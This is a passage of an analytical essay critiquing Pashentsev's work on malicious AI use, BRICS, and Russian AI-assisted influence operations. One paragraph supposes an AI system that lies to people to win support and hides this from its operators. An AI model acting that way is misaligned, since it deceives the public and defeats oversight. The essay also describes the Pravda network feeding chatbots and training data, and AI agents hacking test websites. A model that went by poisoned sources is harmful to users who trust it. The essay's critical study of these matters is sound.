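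Pashentsev wrote or co-wrote eight of the ten country chapters, as well as the introduction and conclusion. Sebekin covered Ethiopia and Romanovski covered Saudi Arabia. Nelson Wong, of a research centre in Shanghai, co-wrote the China chapter with three others, but Pashentsev and Bazarkina, both Moscow scholars, wrote the chapters on Brazil, India and South Africa by themselves and from a distance.

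The introduction's most useful evidence on India is a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG. Between 56% and 75% of people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa trusted AI systems, with India highest and China next, compared with 16% in Finland. Pashentsev believes the West's more negative attitudes make level-one threats more likely to succeed there, which makes sense for scare stories. But he considers hype no less dangerous, and people who already trust AI should be easier to mislead about its benefits. By his scheme, India could therefore be one of the most exposed countries.

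Three contributors to the China chapter also wrote about the country in a journal article that year. In it, Pashentsev and colleagues tried to measure level-one threats by studying how the American channel Fox News covered AI. They collected 496 articles from March 2022 to February 2023 and used the language model RoBERTa to classify each as positive, neutral or negative. The model classified 86% as negative and the rest as neutral.

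They take this as part of an American effort to discredit Chinese AI, but the result weakens that reading, because more than 80% of the articles were negative whichever country the search named, including the United States. They acknowledge this and reply that if Fox is so negative about AI at home, nobody should expect it to be kind about a rival. That may be right, but then the tone scores cannot show that Fox singled China out. Nor can the scores show whether a story was false, which matters because level one requires deliberate distortion. Their evidence for the charge of bias is their own reading of more than 30 headlines. Many of those present Chinese AI as a menace, though some simply report what American politicians had said.

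The article's other cases are better documented but have less to do with AI. The Chinese technology company Tencent reported that hackers had offered free game accounts through QR codes. People who scanned a code had to enter their login details for QQ, a Chinese messaging service, and the hackers then changed the passwords and used the accounts to send pornographic advertisements. A group called SideWinder registered 55 web domains that imitated news organisations, government bodies and companies, to attack targets in Pakistan and China. Pashentsev and his colleagues place such phishing on the border between levels two and three, but they do not say what AI contributed to either attack, and criminals could have carried out both without it.

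The BRICS report leaves out what governments were doing about the threats because, Pashentsev explains, their responses were still taking shape and needed a separate study. The omission makes the countries hard to compare, since a country's exposure depends on its defences as well as its attackers. He did have material to start from in his 2021 report, which describes Chinese officials meeting Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to discuss deepfakes, and telling local offices to tighten security checks on voice software. The China article also covers official countermeasures.

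### The forecasts in late 2026

In his article for the Russian International Affairs Council, based on the BRICS report, Pashentsev forecasts that threats at all three levels will become more dangerous, more varied and more frequent, and will reach more people. He gives no numbers, so almost any outcome would fit this forecast. He also assumes, as a "conservative scenario", that existing kinds of AI will keep growing rapidly until 2040 and prepare the way for general AI. Some of his shorter-term forecasts are specific enough to check.

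Two of them came from an experiment at the University of Illinois. Researchers built websites with security flaws and asked AI agents to break in. GPT-4 succeeded 73.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.7%, while the open models they tested, which anyone can download and run, failed every time. Pashentsev expected open models to catch up with GPT-4 within a year. As he predicted, Meta's Llama 3.1 was roughly level with GPT-4 on standard tests by July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that December. This matters for malicious use because a developer cannot take back an open model once people have copied it.

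Pashentsev also expected GPT-5 to be out by then and able to "hack any site". OpenAI released it in August 2025, a few months later than he had forecast, and it could not do this. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so he may turn out to have been wrong mostly about the timing.

There is less evidence for his forecasts about psychological effects. He wrote that a skilful deepfake could sway undecided Americans and so "bring victory" in the 2024 presidential election, but nobody has shown that one did.

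He also thought that negative attitudes to AI could turn into panic, phobias and "active rejection". As evidence that such attitudes were becoming more common, his introduction to the BRICS report cites the Pew Research Center, which found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The rise then stopped, and Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) put the share at 50% in June 2025. Other Pew surveys found that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, to 34%.

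International results are closer to what Pashentsev expected. Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, resurveyed the 17 countries in the survey he had used and found people less trusting and more worried. Some of that change may have come before his forecast, and more people were using AI despite their worries. The polls also do not separate fears that someone stirred up deliberately, which Pashentsev would count as a level-one threat, from fears that people formed on their own.

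## Who is behind the threat: elites, rival states and Russia's own role

Pashentsev thinks the root of the danger is social crisis and concentrated wealth, which give power to antisocial actors, and that AI gives these actors better tools. In his review of the second expert survey, he wrote that the malicious use of AI threatens psychological security much more in a "sick society" than in a healthy one. The main symptom he identified was inequality. Forbes had counted more than 1,000 billionaires who were richer in 2022 than a year before, while much of the world faced inflation, debt and possible recession. He thought this gap was making political, racial and national conflicts worse in both rich and poor countries.

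Pashentsev attributed the growing danger in the world to the strains of moving to a new stage of human development, not to particular politicians. He wrote that AI could support a "more socially oriented world order" or become a tool of "high-tech undemocratic dictatorships".

### Antisocial elites

In the BRICS report from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, Pashentsev describes a vicious circle in which people who use AI maliciously unsettle the public, the unsettled public destabilises society, and the instability unsettles people further. He argues that the aim is to "win" a worldwide redistribution of assets among a "very narrow circle of superrich".

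His 2024 article for the Russian International Affairs Council explains where such people would get the means. He cites an estimate that by the early 2030s developers could train the largest models with about 1,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. Few organisations could pay for that, so he expects the big technology companies to tighten their control over promising smaller ones. If even the big companies could not afford it, the US government could finance general AI.

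This argument, combined with his third level of threat, points towards a hidden dictatorship. Rulers who could reliably steer people's beliefs would have little need for police or open censorship, and their subjects might not notice they had lost any freedom.

Pashentsev's most convincing argument is that no detection tool will help if people trust neither the companies nor the government running it. Gallup found in 2023 that only 26% of Americans had confidence in the presidency and 27% in the Supreme Court. He thinks fewer lies from politicians would do more good than better filters. American states were passing laws against election deepfakes in 2024, but candidates could still lie about almost anything because the courts protect campaign speech.

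Pashentsev's claim about the superrich has less support. He shows that many billionaires gained during a crisis, but not that they caused it, worked together or used AI to prolong it. He can also be careless in judging motives. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that a badly aligned superintelligence could do the world "grievous harm". By early 2024 Altman's public statements were milder, and Pashentsev thinks this was hardly by chance, because Microsoft had strengthened its position in OpenAI. But Altman gave his warning a month after Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company, so he was still willing to speak about the danger after that deal.

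Fatima Roumate, who heads a research institute in Marrakech, makes a more modest version of the argument. She uses the same terms as Pashentsev, "malicious use of AI" and "international psychological security", but unlike his claim about the superrich, her argument doesn't need a plot. It requires only that companies follow their ordinary commercial interests. Roumate (2020), in *Mechanisms of Advanced International Psychological Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI is strengthening transnational corporations at the expense of states. The companies invest for profit, and governments are left to protect the public. She looks to international law for a remedy but finds the existing texts too weak. The AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, are not binding, and in her view they omit psychological security altogether.

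### General AI as a weapon, strong AI as a culprit

Pashentsev expects humans to remain responsible for the malicious use of AI as long as AI has no will of its own, which covers both today's narrow systems and a general AI. Only a strong AI, which would have a will, could itself be malicious. He thinks this would be most likely if people created it in bad conditions and exposed it to harmful influences, so a sick society would increase this risk too.

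Pashentsev believes people could easily turn general AI into a weapon of mass destruction with many variants. He thinks the same is true of a specialised research system that could take a broad goal from a human and produce new scientific knowledge faster and better than any person. If more actors had such systems than had nuclear weapons in 1945, he argues, somebody would certainly tell one to design a strong AI, and it would probably succeed very quickly.

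The first part of this is plausible. The drug researchers' search for toxic molecules showed on a small scale how people can use a helpful research tool to cause harm. But the experiment doesn't support the word "easily", because it produced a list of molecules, not a weapon. The last step is a guess, since nobody knows how to give a machine a will or whether a more capable machine could work out how to do it.

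His division between human malice and machine malice also leaves out a case that worries many AI safety researchers. An AI system told to win as much support as possible for a policy might start lying to people, and hide this from its operators, because lying works. Nobody involved needs to be malicious, and the system does not need desires in any rich sense. Pashentsev comes close to this case when he writes that some knowledge produced by an advanced research system could destroy society "even without the participation of malicious actors", but he does not explain how such a disaster fits a theory about antisocial people.

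### NATO, American controls and BRICS

Pashentsev is more specific about who is to blame when he writes about international politics. In the same article where he declined to blame particular politicians, he wrote that NATO's "aggressive advance to the East" had provoked the war in Ukraine. Some Western scholars, such as John Mearsheimer, also hold NATO's expansion largely responsible. But Pashentsev's sentence omits the decision by Russia's leaders to invade in February 2022.

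He is similarly suspicious of American rules on AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained models that posed a serious risk to national security, and to share their safety test results. Pashentsev saw this as strict state control over the leading developers and thought it covered practically all of AI. The reporting rule applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few if any had reached, though the threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

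A second proposal worried him more. In January 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would make American cloud companies report foreign clients who trained powerful models "which could be used for malign activity". Pashentsev feared that this vague wording could eventually shut the rest of the world out of American computing power. His fear had some basis, since a year later the same administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced chips to most of the world, although the next administration withdrew it.

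His broader complaint is that two institutions most Americans distrust, Big Tech and the presidency, would together control advanced AI. Russia has a similar arrangement. Its AI sector relies on state-controlled companies such as the bank Sberbank, according to Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), a paper for a Helsinki research centre that advises EU and NATO countries. Russian law also requires telecommunications and social media companies to store users' data for three years and give the FSB security service access to it. In the BRICS report's chapter on Russia, Pashentsev and Darya Bazarkina mention the government's AI agreement with Sberbank but do not object to it.

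Pashentsev proposes BRICS as an alternative to what he calls aggressive military blocs. He notes that its members have more than 45% of the world's population and a larger share of economic output than the G7 (32% against 30%, adjusted for price differences), and he thinks they could solve global problems in everyone's interest. Their size is a poor reason to expect that. Russia, a founding member, has invaded Ukraine, and two other founders, China and India, had a deadly border clash in 2020.

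Pashentsev has a better argument for technological sovereignty, the idea that a country should be able to rely on its own AI. Attackers can adapt AI-made content to a country's culture and to particular ages and professions, so depending on foreign systems is risky. Gregory Asmolov sees a risk in the idea itself. In *The rise of AI sovereignty*, Asmolov (2026) treats it as an authoritarian vision of technology that now shapes how the world governs AI. He connects it with reflexive control, a Soviet theory about feeding an opponent ideas that lead him to choose what you want. Reflexive control may explain part of the idea's appeal, but elected governments in Europe, Brazil and India also want to depend less on American companies, for reasons of their own.

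In practice, most countries cannot build advanced AI alone. Hanhijärvi reports that leading companies in BRICS countries have begun to replace American models with Chinese, Russian and Emirati ones. A country like Ethiopia would still depend on a foreign supplier if it made the same switch.

### Threats to Russia

Pashentsev has co-written two accounts of Russia's own exposure. The earlier is *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use* (Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko, 2023). The later, the chapter in the BRICS report, repeats long passages from it, so the two are not independent.

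Most of the threats inside Russia are crimes. In September 2021 fraudsters used a deepfake of the banker Oleg Tinkov to collect people's names and phone numbers. During the pandemic, attackers made the chatbot on Gosuslugi, the state's website for public services, deny that the coronavirus existed and threaten vaccinated people with death. The Russian regulator removed or blocked more than 7,200 phishing sites and pages in the first quarter of 2023, up from fewer than 2,000 a year earlier, but these figures do not show how many of the criminals used AI.

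Passengers on the Moscow metro can pay by showing their faces to a camera, but after a year and a half fewer than 2% of Muscovites had signed up. In the paper, Pashentsev and colleagues blame this partly on opponents of progress and human rights activists, who say such technology is meant to give the government and companies control over citizens. They call the situation a "vivid example" of a level-one threat, which Pashentsev defines as a deliberate distortion.

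Pashentsev and his colleagues give no evidence that the activists were distorting anything. In July 2023, a few months after the journal accepted the paper, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in Nikolay Glukhin's case. Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify him after a peaceful one-man protest in the metro in 2019, and then to find and arrest him there. The paper's authors recognise that criminals could steal biometric data and that wider use of the cameras could bring new risks. They do not consider misuse by the police, although Pashentsev's list of antisocial actors includes corrupt state institutions.

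The external threats in both texts are American. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, described how his company and others helped move the Ukrainian government's data to data centres elsewhere in Europe. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, confirmed that the United States ran offensive, defensive and information operations in support of Ukraine. Pashentsev and his co-authors infer that these operations needed Big Tech, and that American agenda-setting is openly subordinate to military and political interests. But Smith was describing data storage, and Nakasone did not say that technology companies took part or that anyone had steered the news.

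The BRICS chapter adds three cases at the third level. In 2017 Google's parent company announced that it would rank the state outlets RT and Sputnik lower in its results. In 2020 the American campaign group RepresentUs made deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, in which the two leaders told Americans that the United States would ruin its own democracy without their help. In June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake appeal on radio and television in several Russian regions, in which Putin appeared to declare martial law and mobilisation.

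Only the fake appeal is a clear case of malicious deception. Google announced its decision openly, and RepresentUs ended its videos with a statement that the footage was not real. Bazarkina and Pashentsev write that the fake appeal opened "a new stage" of psychological confrontation in the war. But the chapter does not mention that more than a year earlier, in March 2022, hackers had broken into a Ukrainian news channel's website and posted a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms.

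### Where Pashentsev agrees with Russian policy

Much of this resembles official Russian thinking. In its 2016 information security doctrine, the government accused foreign intelligence services of using psychological influence to destabilise other countries, and complained of discrimination against Russian media abroad. In its 2021 national security strategy, it also accused transnational corporations of censoring the internet. Pashentsev likewise writes about RT's lower ranking, hostile American agencies and overbearing technology companies.

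Russia's official position on AI is narrower than Pashentsev's. ICSPSC's chapter on Russia quotes a principle in the 2019 national AI strategy against using AI to intentionally harm citizens or organisations. Bazarkina and Pashentsev comment that Russia gives priority to second-level threats, such as fraud and hacking, and that the strategy leaves room to regulate the other two levels. They rely on the 2019 text, although Putin amended the strategy in February 2024, two months before the report came out.

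Pashentsev's views are also close to what BRICS leaders say publicly. At the 2023 summit, Xi Jinping called for members to "jointly fend off risks" and develop broadly agreed standards for AI. The leaders' statement on AI from their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro puts the United Nations at the centre of global governance, as Pashentsev's network proposed in 2019.

Pashentsev differs from the official documents mainly in how he explains the threat. The doctrine and the security strategy present foreign influence as an attack on traditional Russian values, a theme missing from both of his accounts of Russia. A left-wing critic in the West could share his concern with the superrich and corrupt state institutions. Similarities between his wording and that of the documents do not show that anybody told him what to write, and he was already making some of these arguments about Latin America before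 he studied AI.

But Pashentsev does not apply this explanation to Russia. Russia has its own very rich elite with close ties to the state, yet the only billionaire in the chapter on Russia is Tinkov, who appears because fraudsters used his likeness.

### Russian campaigns that use AI

Russian operations abroad appear in that chapter only as American accusations, chiefly that Russia tried to help Donald Trump in the 2016 election. They do not appear in the paper on personal data. The Kremlin has consistently denied interfering in American elections. For a Russian reply, Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of RT and Sputnik, who said Google's statement to Congress confirmed that the company had found no manipulation of its platform by RT.

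The word "accusations" was too weak by the time the report came out, because in November 2022 the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin had said he had interfered in American elections and would continue to do so. He later said he had founded the Internet Research Agency, the best-known Russian troll farm. Prigozhin, who had grown rich on state contracts and paid people to manipulate the public in secret, is a clear example of what Pashentsev means by an antisocial actor.

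Since then the evidence about AI has become much stronger. Hanhijärvi finds that networks linked to Russia and China have used AI tools in their campaigns since at least 2022. CopyCop, a Russian network that involves the American fugitive John Mark Dougan, used AI to invent journalists for hundreds of fake news sites. The CounterCloud developer did the same in 2023 but kept the results behind a password. Another operation, Matryoshka, made videos in which AI copies of well-known academics urged Ukraine to surrender. In spring 2024 more than 40 accounts used text-to-speech software to spread pro-Kremlin stories about Ukraine and the European elections.

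RT belongs on this list as well as among the victims. In July 2024, American agencies reported that it had used an AI-assisted program to run fake accounts on social media. The BRICS report had come out three months earlier, so Pashentsev could not have included this, but it makes the chapter's description of RT as a target of AI look incomplete.

When Pashentsev drew up his scheme, he did not anticipate an operation like the Pravda network, whose likely readers are machines. The network runs more than 200 websites and publishes thousands of articles a day that few humans would want to read. Chatbots, Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X have cited the sites, which suggests that the network's material has entered search results and the data companies use to train AI. Hanhijärvi cautions that it is hard to prove the operators intended this. If so, they are attacking people's minds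 through AI systems that others built and users trust.

Most of these campaigns have reached few real people. Hanhijärvi describes Russian efforts as often uncoordinated and amateurish, and she finds that the country's AI abilities fall short of its ambitions, partly because of sanctions and a shortage of money and chips. The operators mostly use publicly available tools, including Western chatbots. Leaked documents show that they measure success partly by Western media attention, so a widely publicized warning about a failed campaign can help the people who ran it. This evidence supports Pashentsev's view that AI makes propaganda cheap, but it gives little support to his fear that AI will soon let antisocial groups control what the public thinks.

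Hanhijärvi set out to study only Russia and China, so the findings don't rule out similar activity by other governments. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University and the analysis company Graphika described a covert pro-Western network that had run for years on Facebook, Twitter and other platforms. Some of its fake personas had AI-generated faces. Meta, Facebook's owner, later linked part of the network to people associated with the US military. Those accounts had trouble finding an audience too.
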